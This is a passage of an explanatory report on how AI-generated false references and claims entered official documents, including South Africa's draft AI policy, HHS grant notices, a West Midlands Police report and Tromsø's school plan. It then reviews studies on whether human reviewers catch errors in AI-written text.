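The notice in the Gazette called the draft a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure", according to UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). Reviewers may therefore have read the draft less strictly, expecting the public to find its faults. The public found them after the Cabinet had approved the draft.

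### Two letters and a news story

Tyronne McCrindle runs Article One, an organisation that promotes public participation in government. He first wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, asking for more time to comment on the draft. A few days later, someone told McCrindle that a journal in the reference list did not exist. He looked more closely and found six sources that seemed invented. The minister's office had meanwhile replied that it could not commit to an extension, so on 24 April McCrindle wrote again, listing the six sources and arguing that the public now needed extra time to verify everything else.

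The news site News24 published its own check the next day. In *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), it reported that at least six of the 67 references were made up, and printed five of them:

| Supposed journal | Title | What News24 found |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Policy Journal* | "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa" | No trace of the journal or the article |
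| *South African Journal of Philosophy* | "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa" | The managing editor denied publishing it |
| *Journal of African Law* | "Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa" | The article is not in the cited issue |
| *AI & Society* | "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa" | The editor-in-chief could not locate it |
| *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* | "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa" | The managing editor denied publishing it |

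The two flat denials are the best evidence. The editor of the philosophy journal added that nobody with the first author's surname had ever published there. A reviewer could have discovered that the *AI Policy Journal* doesn't exist by searching for its name, but the other four journals are real, so a reviewer would have had to search for the articles to catch those references.

The six false references make up 9% of the 67 listed, far above the 1.3% that NOTUS found in the MAHA report. A reviewer who looked up ten references at random would have had almost a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the six. The true share may be higher, since News24 could not determine how many references were false. Some entries were public submissions and other documents not presented as journal articles, so the share among the academic articles was higher. It isn't clear whether News24 and McCrindle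 reached the number six independently.

Johan Fourie, an economic historian, checked three of the references for News24 and concluded that none existed. He then tried an AI tool, which gave the same result.

### From "minor discrepancies" to withdrawal

The department first told News24 that it was reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies" and that these "technical referencing matters" did not affect the substance of the policy. This response resembled those of the White House and Deloitte.

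Malatsi rejected that defence on 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that he withdrew the whole document, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility. The department's argument had some merit, since a government can propose an ethics board without a journal article to support it. But the department had asked the public to comment on the research as well as the policy, and some of that research did not exist.

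He also promised "consequence management", the South African term for discipline, for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance". That implies somebody had the job of quality assurance. The African National Congress (ANC), the largest party in the coalition government, demanded the officials' names, but the department has not published them.

The formal withdrawal came well after the announcement. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported the Cabinet's agreement on 5 June, and the notice appeared in the Gazette on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The original deadline for comments was 10 June, so the consultation had formally run its full length before the withdrawal took effect.

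### The hearing of 26 May

On 28 April, Malatsi asked to explain himself to the committee once the department had finished its internal investigation (Mzekandaba, *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*, 2026). Parliament announced a briefing for 26 May on the circumstances of the withdrawal (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). The investigation was still in its final stages on 26 May, so officials could decline to answer some of the most important questions.

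According to ITWeb, the members called the department's presentation "brief" and complained that it dealt with remedies rather than with what had happened. Most of the useful information came out in answers to their questions.

Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of those answers. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, told the committee that two officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. They had not disclosed this during drafting. Malatsi said he learned of it only after News24's questions led to internal checks.

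Subrathie, an ANC member, asked whether AI had been used to develop the policy and, if so, whether a person had supervised it. Malatsi answered that the ministry had worked on the document at several stages without seeing any "red flags". He said "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", and called this his own failure of oversight. He also said that drafts sometimes carry a warning that their references are unverified, but that this one did not.

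Officials told Parliament three things that readers could not have learned from the published policy: that someone had edited it with ChatGPT, how often the ministry had seen the draft, and that nobody there had looked up the sources. The policy is not known to contain the telltale markers found in the MAHA report, so the text did not reveal the ChatGPT edit.

The officials' explanations also changed over time:

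| Date | Speaker | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| April, before News24's story | The department | "Minor referencing discrepancies" |
| 26 April | Malatsi | Most plausibly, someone included AI-generated citations without verifying them |
| 12 May | Malatsi | Someone used generative AI "irresponsibly" during drafting |
| 26 May | Jordan-Dyani | Officials edited the text with ChatGPT, and the references came from a Chilean document |
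| 26 May | Malatsi | Nobody disclosed the use of AI, and the department had no system for catching it |
| September | Malatsi | "We didn't interrogate the bibliography" |

Some of these changes are to be expected as an investigation progresses, but "editing" and "AI-generated citations" describe different tasks. Asking a model to improve the prose of a finished draft should not produce six new articles. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reported that Malatsi spoke at the same hearing of undisclosed AI use "in compiling the references", which fits the evidence better. Deloitte likewise said it used AI to complete and format citations, and there too the results went well beyond tidying.

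The committee also heard about the ChatGPT use second-hand, from Jordan-Dyani. The two officials who admitted it did not testify, so members could not ask them what they had typed, which version of the draft they had used or who had read the result. Their reported admission is still good evidence that someone used ChatGPT, because they had little to gain by inventing it. It is much weaker evidence that they used it only for editing, because that is the milder thing to admit.

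### The document from Chile

When members asked for the root cause, Jordan-Dyani pointed to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish into English and used as background material. She called it "the source at which the information emanates" for the references. The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni Diko, asked whether the invented references in South Africa's policy had come from the Chilean document. Jordan-Dyani would not confirm that and said the question was part of the investigation.

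Part of this account is plausible. The department had compared its 2024 framework with the strategies of several countries, including Chile, so its officials probably had Chilean material available.

The titles of the invented articles are hard to reconcile with that explanation, however. Of the five that News24 printed, four mention South Africa and the fifth mentions Africa. A Chilean document would be unlikely to cite four articles about South Africa. Translation would not have added South Africa to a title, and these references name journals that publish in English.

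ChatGPT could have invented the references while adapting the Chilean document. If an official gave it the translated text and asked for a version suited to South Africa, it might have adapted the reference list too, turning a Chilean title into a South African one. This is a guess, but the department could test it by publishing the Chilean document so that anyone could compare the two reference lists.

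It also matters when the references entered the draft. If they were there by February, the directors-general agreed to a document that contained them. If someone added them in a last edit before the Cabinet met, earlier reviewers could not have caught them, as may have happened with Newfoundland's Education Accord. All five printed references are dated between 2021 and 2023, and the department began work on the draft in 2024. This suggests that the references were added early, but only weakly, because drafters and models often cite work a few years old. The saved versions of the file should show when they were added.

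### Whether the blame stops at two officials

The department suspended two officials on 30 April while it investigated, as Moyo reported in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (2026). A Sunday newspaper named two men, citing unnamed government sources, according to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026), but the department released no names. Jordan-Dyani told the committee that a precautionary suspension was not a finding of guilt.

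Committee members doubted that the actions of two people could explain the failure, because the draft had gone through several stages of writing, review and approval. They worried that the department was using the pair as scapegoats for its own lack of oversight. Jordan-Dyani denied any "scapegoating". Malatsi accepted part of the criticism, saying that "we have both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

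The people challenge Malatsi described was that officials had used AI without disclosing it. The systems challenge was that the department relied on disclosure and could not detect undisclosed use. He believed the lack of "AI authentication and verification systems" had left the department unable to spot the false references.

The second half of that argument is too generous to the reviewers, who could have exposed the references without an AI-detection system by checking whether each source existed. McCrindle found six suspicious sources by looking more closely at the list, and Fourie checked three by looking for them. This check would have worked whether a chatbot, a careless official or a Chilean ministry had produced the references.

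Disclosure might not have helped much either. Malatsi suggested that the officials' silence, more than their use of AI, turned a drafting mistake into a question of credibility. But if they had disclosed using ChatGPT "for editing", a reviewer would probably have checked the prose more closely than the bibliography.

A second case supports the view that the system was at fault. In the same week, News24 found more than 100 false references in the Home Affairs department's white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the Cabinet had also approved (TechCentral, 2026). Home Affairs also suspended two officials. It argued that its policy was unaffected because the false references were in a separate list that the text never cited. The two papers came from different departments under different ministers, but they took the same route to the Cabinet, and at least 106 false references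 got through.

The officials who used ChatGPT are still responsible. A drafter who adds a source to a reference list vouches for it, and is usually best placed to know where it came from. Later reviewers had less reason to be suspicious, but there were many more of them, and any one could have stopped the draft.

Everyone in the hearing had an interest in how responsibility was divided. Jordan-Dyani heads the department that both drafted the policy and was investigating the failure. If its investigators blame undisclosed AI use by two subordinates, senior managers will receive less of the blame. Malatsi had signed the Gazette notice, and the fact that officials didn't disclose their AI use helps explain why he noticed nothing.

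His questioners weren't neutral either. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance, the ANC's main rival within the coalition, while Subrathie and Sangoni Diko belong to the ANC. Before the hearing, Sangoni Diko had accused him of looking for a "scape-bot", according to TechCentral. MyBroadband pointed out that the ANC's statement did not mention its own ministers or President Cyril Ramaphosa, who had also approved the draft. Members pressed Malatsi hard on the ministry's oversight, but in the reported exchanges, none asked what the rest of the Cabinet had read.

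The most reliable parts of the testimony are those that reflect badly on the speaker. Malatsi gained nothing by admitting that his ministry had not verified the references, or by agreeing that the government could not lead AI policy by itself. Claims that shift attention to two silent officials or to a document from another country need support from records.

Jordan-Dyani said that hearings would begin within weeks and that the department intended to finish within 60 days, which would have been late July at the latest. She promised to report the results to the committee. The department does not appear to have published an outcome.

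### What the minister's office read

At a conference on government technology in September, Malatsi described his office's feedback on the policy as "very, very robust" from the first draft onwards, as Schutters reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026). In an account published the same week, Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026), he also admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography".

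Both remarks can be true, though only the first flatters him. An office can send a draft back several times with detailed comments on its proposals without ever reading the last pages. Each round of comments may have made the document seem more thoroughly checked than it was.

"We" presumably means Malatsi and his staff. He can say with authority what they did, but not what the directors-general or the other ministers did. It is fairly safe to infer from the result that nobody else looked up the references, since a single search for the *AI Policy Journal* should have made a reviewer suspicious.

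### A panel, a redraft and another silence

Malatsi appointed a panel of seven outside experts in May to review the draft. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs it, and the other members include AI researchers, lawyers and governance specialists. The members are unpaid. The department still writes the policy, while the panel challenges its positions, assesses the evidence and references, and recommends changes. The department also promised internal rules on the use of AI.

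The panel has the task of looking at the references, which no named group had the first time. Whether that works depends partly on timing. In May, Jeanette Morwane, the official in charge of the redraft, presented a plan in which the panel would do most of its review in July and August, and the department would write the new draft in August and September. Anything added during that writing needs another check. Morwane said the panel would advise throughout the process, so its members may see the final reference list. But unpaid experts with other jobs are more likely to spend their time on the policy than on looking up page numbers, unless someone asks them to check the references.

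Malatsi told the committee that much of the first draft's content had faced no significant challenge, which overstated how well it had been received. The technology investor Stafford Masie had warned publicly that the policy could regulate South Africa out of the global AI economy, and McCrindle thought it failed to address specific harms. These objections received less attention after the invented references were discovered.

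The timetable has slipped since May, when the department planned to take the new draft to the Cabinet in November and December and publish it for comment in January 2027. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that by late October the drafting team was working towards that deadline, and that the Cabinet was due to receive the policy by March 2027, with public comment to follow. The government's financial year ends in March, so it will almost certainly miss its target of a final policy in 2026/27. Skipping a check of 67 references, which would have taken one person a few days, has delayed the policy by about a year.

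The redraft will not be published until the Cabinet approves it for comment, as Whitehead reported in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026). That is normal for a Cabinet document, but it means McCrindle, News24 and other outside readers will again see the references only after all the official approvals.

In November, the officials working on the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new policy (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Members, who were by then considering a separate AI law, could not learn from them who was checking the new reference list.

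## Findings by a court and by independent inquiries

At the South African hearing, members of Parliament heard about the drafting only from the people who ran the ministry and the department. Courts and outside investigators can often learn more because they can compare accounts from different sides. A federal court in the United States, a police inspectorate and a parliamentary committee in Britain, and a law firm in Norway have examined three other documents with false references or facts.

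### Seven articles on "body literacy"

The US Congress has paid for local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy since 2010 and set aside $101 million for them in 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). HHS, the department whose secretary had chaired the MAHA commission, distributes the money. On 23 June 2026 it issued two notices with conditions for new grants. Applicants had a month to apply and had to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions when healthy. On 26 June, HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. They had funded more than 50 programmes, according to Langreo's *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (2026).

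Hennepin County (2026), which includes Minneapolis, sued HHS on 14 July together with another county and two nonprofits. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles HHS had cited on body literacy and stated in a sworn declaration that she could not find five of them as cited. Of these, two seemed to be entirely made up, and three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

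Those real articles did not support HHS's claims either, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). HHS cited one for a statement about adolescents' sexual decisions, but it is about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners. HHS cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but that article reviews family planning methods based on tracking fertility. Correcting the wrong journal names would therefore not have fixed these references.

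Talmor worked for the plaintiffs, so she had an interest in finding faults. But she swore to her results, and HHS could have refuted her by producing the missing articles.

### Why the law required evidence

Congress reserves three-quarters of the grant money, known as Tier 1, for repeating programmes that "rigorous evaluation" has proved effective. The rest, Tier 2, pays for developing and testing new ideas. HHS made body literacy a condition of both. For Tier 1, that meant somebody must already have run a body literacy programme and shown that it worked. But HHS wrote in the Tier 1 notice that there was a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and a witness for the plaintiffs knew of no curriculum that centred on body literacy and also met the other conditions.

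Crosscheck argues that the false references appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none existed. This is a fair description of their location, and models do seem to invent more references on subjects with a small literature. Crosscheck also suggests that the footnotes appeared because HHS needed research, but nobody has shown what the drafters intended. Even seven genuine articles wouldn't have met the Tier 1 requirement, because Congress asked for tested programmes, not research that makes an idea look promising.

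In earlier rounds, HHS used its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Evidence Review, a process similar to peer review, to identify programmes eligible for Tier 1. The 2026 notice for Tier 1 does not mention the review. The review did not assess footnotes, but a reviewer looking for evaluations of body literacy would have found none.

### What the judge held

Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the new policy was "arbitrary and capricious". A court can set aside a federal agency's decision on that ground if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A judge may not replace the agency's policy with one the judge thinks is better. Judge Cooper accepted that HHS could form its own views on teenage pregnancy, including whether it was worth preventing, but said the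 agency had to respect the limits set by Congress and explain its choices.

Most of the faults the judge found had nothing to do with references. HHS told grantees not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors but did not define the word. It did not address the weak evidence for teaching only abstinence, or explain why every experimental project needed to include body literacy. It also changed its position without acknowledging that it had. The opinion covers the false references in one sentence, with supporting citations, on page 46 of 61, and the judge would almost certainly have reached the same result without them.

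In that sentence, he wrote that some of the studies "appear either not to exist" or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". A hallmark is a typical sign, so he did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. He cited no evidence about how HHS had drafted the notices, and he didn't need any, because a policy without evidence is equally unreasonable whether AI or a person made up its footnotes. AI is the most likely source of two wholly invented articles, but that is an inference from the text.

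Crosscheck overstates the ruling when it writes that Judge Cooper "found" that HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist. The judge made the remark provisionally, without the full record of the agency's decision. Crosscheck also attributes a quotation about the two tiers to the wrong appeals court, so its account needs checking against the opinion.

HHS said little in its defence. In its brief, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it argued that an emergency hearing did not allow a full discussion of the merits. At the hearing, its lawyer said that not all the teaching had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Judge Cooper rejected the lawyer's claim because HHS's notices required grantees to promote both, and a court may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision. In discussing the false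 references, he recorded no explanation from HHS.

In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. HHS could still reissue the notices under the earlier guidelines. The judge did not restore the cancelled grants, because a different court may have sole authority over disputes about grant agreements. King County, Washington, one of the plaintiffs, had told him that its money would run out within two months and that three years of research would largely be wasted.

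HHS can appeal the order, but Crosscheck found no notice of appeal on the court's docket on 1 September. If the case continues, HHS will normally have to produce the record behind its decision. The record might show where the references came from, although agencies usually leave out internal drafts. The judge did not identify the officials who wrote or approved the notices.

### A football match that never took place

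On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. Three weeks earlier, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, which brings together the police, council and other bodies, had advised Villa not to give them tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this, mainly because of disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. The decision drew heavy criticism, so the group met again on 24 October, and the police gave it a written report.

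According to that report, Maccabi's last match in the United Kingdom was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. Although this was an invented event rather than an invented reference, an existence check would also have caught it, because match results are public.

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to look into the force's evidence. The chief inspector reported his preliminary views on 14 January 2026: Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the meetings. Cooke's team interviewed the chief constable, more junior commanders and the Dutch officers who had policed the Amsterdam match. He listed eight inaccuracies in the police report, including the match against West Ham and these claims about Amsterdam:

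| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw "innocent members of the public into the river" | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one alleged assault on one driver |
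| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The force had already assessed the official Dutch reports that contradicted the claims about the river and the injured officers. Checking whether the evidence supported those claims would have required only rereading the reports.

### How the chief constable's account changed

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, twice gave MPs a wrong explanation for the West Ham match, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the match had come from an AI search. On 6 January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He also told Cooke that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report.

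But another person from the force told the inspectors "in clear terms" that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee on 12 January, saying he had learned about Copilot while the force was responding to the inspectorate. The inspection revealed the use of Copilot when two rounds of questions in Parliament had not, probably because Cooke's team also spoke to more junior people in the force.

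The committee concluded that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. Nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, and the staff involved had not at first told him or his assistant chief constable about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee thought he showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity" by not finding out before he testified again.

The committee also found that AI had contributed more than the West Ham match. It had seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, and that some of them were in a letter the police sent on 10 October, six days before the group decided. It does not specify which claims came from Copilot.

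Such claims are hard to trace afterwards, as the figures for Dutch officers show. The committee lists the figure of 2,000 among the questionable statements in the October letter, some of which came from AI. But Cooke found a similar figure in the force's record of a video call with Dutch commanders. Guildford called the later figure of 5,000 a "professional assumption", whereas the Dutch officers recalled mentioning 5,000 when discussing a match in Paris. Nobody made a recording of the call, and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after writing them up in an email.

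### Who approved the police report

British police run a major event with a "gold" commander who sets the strategy, a "silver" commander who plans how to carry it out, and several "bronze" commanders who have specific tasks. The silver commander wrote the report of 24 October, apparently with approval from the most senior level of the force. The bronze commander for intelligence had no part in it, and some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit.

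Unlike many policy departments, West Midlands Police had a unit that could have validated the material, but the report's author did not submit all of it to that unit. A review by another police body, the UK Football Policing Unit, was dated 21 October, too early to help because the written report was not yet finished.

The advisory group was the last body that could have challenged the report. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" placed on it. The committee criticised the group for accepting the police's recommendation without enough challenge, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The committee also recognised that members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation in its own area of expertise.

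Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The order of events supports this explanation. The police had already suggested reconsidering whether away fans should attend. The chair then asked for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the police's reply included claims from Copilot. Officers who thought Maccabi's fans were unusually dangerous had little reason to doubt a search result that fitted that view. They might also have accepted the same claims from a newspaper.

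The false match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report for the later meeting. The other Copilot claims could have influenced the decision, but the police had other reasons for concern, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham were threatening to arm themselves. The headline of Harris (2026), *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, therefore overstates AI's role.

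On the day Cooke's letter came out, Mahmood said she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026). Guildford left the force soon afterwards. Copilot was only part of the reason, since Cooke had also criticised poor record keeping, one-sided public statements and the failure to consult local Jewish people in time. In September 2026, the police complaints watchdog was still investigating Guildford and three other officers and staff for possible gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

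### Tromsø's school plan

On 18 February 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø published a plan to reorganise its schools and nurseries, with a background report on the evidence. Staff at the local university checked the references in March while preparing a response on behalf of its teacher training programme. They found that some of the sources did not seem to exist and told the media. iTromsø (2025), a local newspaper, broke the story, and the municipality admitted using AI and halted the consultation.

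The municipality then hired PwC's Norwegian law firm to evaluate what had happened. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) is based on interviews and on documents that PwC and the municipality agreed were relevant. PwC did not independently verify what people told it. It examined the organisation rather than individual conduct, and only events up to publication. PwC was evaluating its own client and had no legal power over its witnesses.

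PwC gives an unusually clear account of how the references arose. Three people did most of the writing. Members of the project group encouraged the use of AI to make the work easier, mostly through ChatGPT on private accounts. Someone gave ChatGPT a finished text about school size to summarise, then asked it for sources. It supplied references to works that do not exist, and these went into the chapter on research.

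PwC lists seven of the invented references. One is a 2019 analysis of centralisation and the use of resources in combined schools and nurseries, supposedly published by the University of Stavanger. The text was written before the sources were added, as with Deloitte's health workforce plan in Newfoundland.

### A comment in the margin

Someone commented in the working draft of the Tromsø report, asking whether AI had generated the sources. The working group told PwC that it had started checking the reference list but never finished. PwC found that no single person was responsible for checking quality, so nobody had to answer the comment before the report could be published.

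The group also had little time, and it lost two days when the municipality moved the deadline forward. Several senior managers received the documents on Friday 14 February, and the group presented the documents to the heads of schools and other units on Monday. One manager had received a draft two weeks earlier because of a holiday, but PwC does not report that the manager used the extra time to check the sources. Managers read for the general argument, and several people told PwC that this reading was too superficial to catch faulty references.

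The municipality already had rules that should have helped. Under its AI policy of September 2024, staff were never to trust AI text without checking it. But staff received no training, and the policy may not yet have been in force when someone asked ChatGPT for the sources. The education department also had a procedure for political business that included a manager's review of the text, but some of the writers had never heard of the procedure. It included a specific reminder for managers to check the wording of the proposed decision, but its summary of the review stage does not mention references. The group had listed 21 risks to the project, including delays and opposition from residents, but not the use of AI or poor quality control.

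### Whether the references influenced the plan

PwC concluded that the invented references had not affected the proposal, because the municipal council had decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That decision reasonably explains why the plan proposed them, but PwC's other findings make its conclusion less certain.

The council's 2021 decision set overriding principles, which included the quality of education and a systematic analysis of any changes. Its preference for fewer and larger schools ranked below these and had to give way if it conflicted with them. The false references were in a chapter on how school size affects quality, the evidence the council would have needed to judge whether there was a conflict. PwC also found it unclear what had been decisive for the plan or how the writers had weighed the principles. If so, it is hard to be sure that the chapter made no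 difference.

A better argument for PwC's view is that the writers asked for sources after they had written their text, so the invented works cannot have led them to their original claims. But residents and councillors who read the published report could have taken the references as independent support for closing a school.

Kari Henriksen, the director responsible for education and the formal owner of the project, stepped down after the discovery. She said a leader has to take responsibility for errors in her area, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*. The municipality's most senior official left later, but SKUP (2026), a Norwegian foundation for investigative journalism, links that departure to an investigation of municipal contracts.

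iTromsø continued to investigate. It built its own AI detector and concluded that central parts of the report contained generic machine-written language, which is weak evidence because such detectors make mistakes. It later obtained something much better. After a long series of complaints, it won a decision that chat logs fall under Norway's freedom-of-information law, and it received several hundred pages of them, according to iTromsø (2026). The newspaper reported that the logs showed poor control over how staff had used ChatGPT. Such logs are the best evidence of what a drafter asked for, and neither Deloitte's released letters nor the published British findings include them.

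### What the formal powers added

Formal powers did not always produce the fullest account. PwC could not force anyone to talk, yet it described the request to ChatGPT and the unanswered comment in the draft. Its promise to examine the organisation instead of individuals may have made people more willing to admit mistakes. In Birmingham, where careers were at risk, the inspectors heard contradictory accounts. But readers of PwC's report must trust unnamed witnesses whose statements nobody tested.

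The American court learned nothing about the drafting, but it used a power the other bodies lacked and held HHS to the reasons in the original notices. HHS therefore couldn't fix its case for body literacy by supplying new references, the way the White House had fixed the MAHA report. HHS also had the burden of responding to a sworn declaration, whereas a department can ignore a reporter's questions.

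Each proceeding was also limited to its own question. Judge Cooper had to decide whether a policy was probably unlawful, so he did not need to ask who wrote the footnotes. Cooke assessed a police force's performance and left individual misconduct to the complaints watchdog. The committee of MPs relied partly on confidential evidence, so outsiders cannot check its finding about the additional Copilot claims. PwC did not examine how Tromsø municipality handled the affair after publication, including how quickly and openly it responded.

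The consequences for individuals depended more on rank than on any finding about who made the error. Guildford and Henriksen lost their leadership posts, and neither the inspectorate nor PwC publicly named the person who used the AI tool. South Africa's communications department had instead suspended two officials who admitted using ChatGPT, while the minister and the director-general stayed in office.

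## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors in AI-written text

Senior managers in Tromsø had a weekend to read the school plan, and none of them stopped the invented references. Whether that was unusually careless depends on how often people catch errors in machine-written text. Researchers have tested this mostly on doctors, because it is easy to insert a wrong diagnosis and check whether the doctor catches it. Others have studied reviewers of research papers, whose work is closer to approving a report.

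These studies apply to different people in the review chain. Automation bias affects people who know a machine produced the text, and in several of the cases only the drafters knew. South Africa's minister and the chief constable in Birmingham said they had not known anyone had used a chatbot. If so, they were trusting their colleagues' work rather than placing too much trust in a chatbot.

### Doctors given wrong advice

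The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Parasuraman and Manzey later combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People are most likely to skip their own check when they have many other things to think about, as many drafters do in the last week before publication.

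The clearest measurement in *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested grade from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
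|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those images wrong. They were also looking at the evidence itself, whereas someone reading a reference list sees only a description of it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with a real chatbot, found a smaller loss. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional help from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the chatbot's recommendations on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the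 others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the scores average all six cases, a doctor who read a wrong recommendation probably lost much more than 14 points. The trial shows that wrong recommendations could still mislead doctors who had taken the course, but it had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show that the course was useless.

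Relying on AI is often sensible, which makes the habit hard to break. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but participants did worse with wrong advice than with none. Someone drafting a report who has watched ChatGPT format 50 references correctly is in much the same position as the radiologists after their first ten mammograms.

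### Experts on their own ground

Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them questions they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that did not find the bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly.

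That fits a small breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, in which more training strongly protected radiology residents from wrong AI estimates (odds ratio 0.09). The size of the effect is uncertain because only 20 residents took part. Expertise does not protect reviewers completely, as Dratsch's very experienced radiologists show.

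Evidence from everyday practice is more encouraging still. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers reading doctors' notes did little better than chance at telling which patients had first talked to a chatbot, which they took as evidence that the doctors had not copied its assessments. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from computer logs that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies that AI had drafted for them to send to patients. But people also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, people tended to override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms were more accurate, and that highly trained experts did so most.

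But a reviewer can ignore an AI draft without finding its errors. A doctor who dislikes a drafted reply can write two sentences of her own, with the patient's message in front of her. A minister who receives a policy with 67 references can't do the same, and if nobody has disclosed the use of AI, even a reader who strongly distrusts AI has no reason to apply that distrust.

### Citations, warnings and money

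Fluent prose is a popular explanation for why people believe chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

There is better evidence on citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 303 people recruited online. (Three of the researchers worked for Deloitte's American firm.) Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw no citations, some one and some five. For part of the group, the researchers replaced the real citations with random links from other people's questions.

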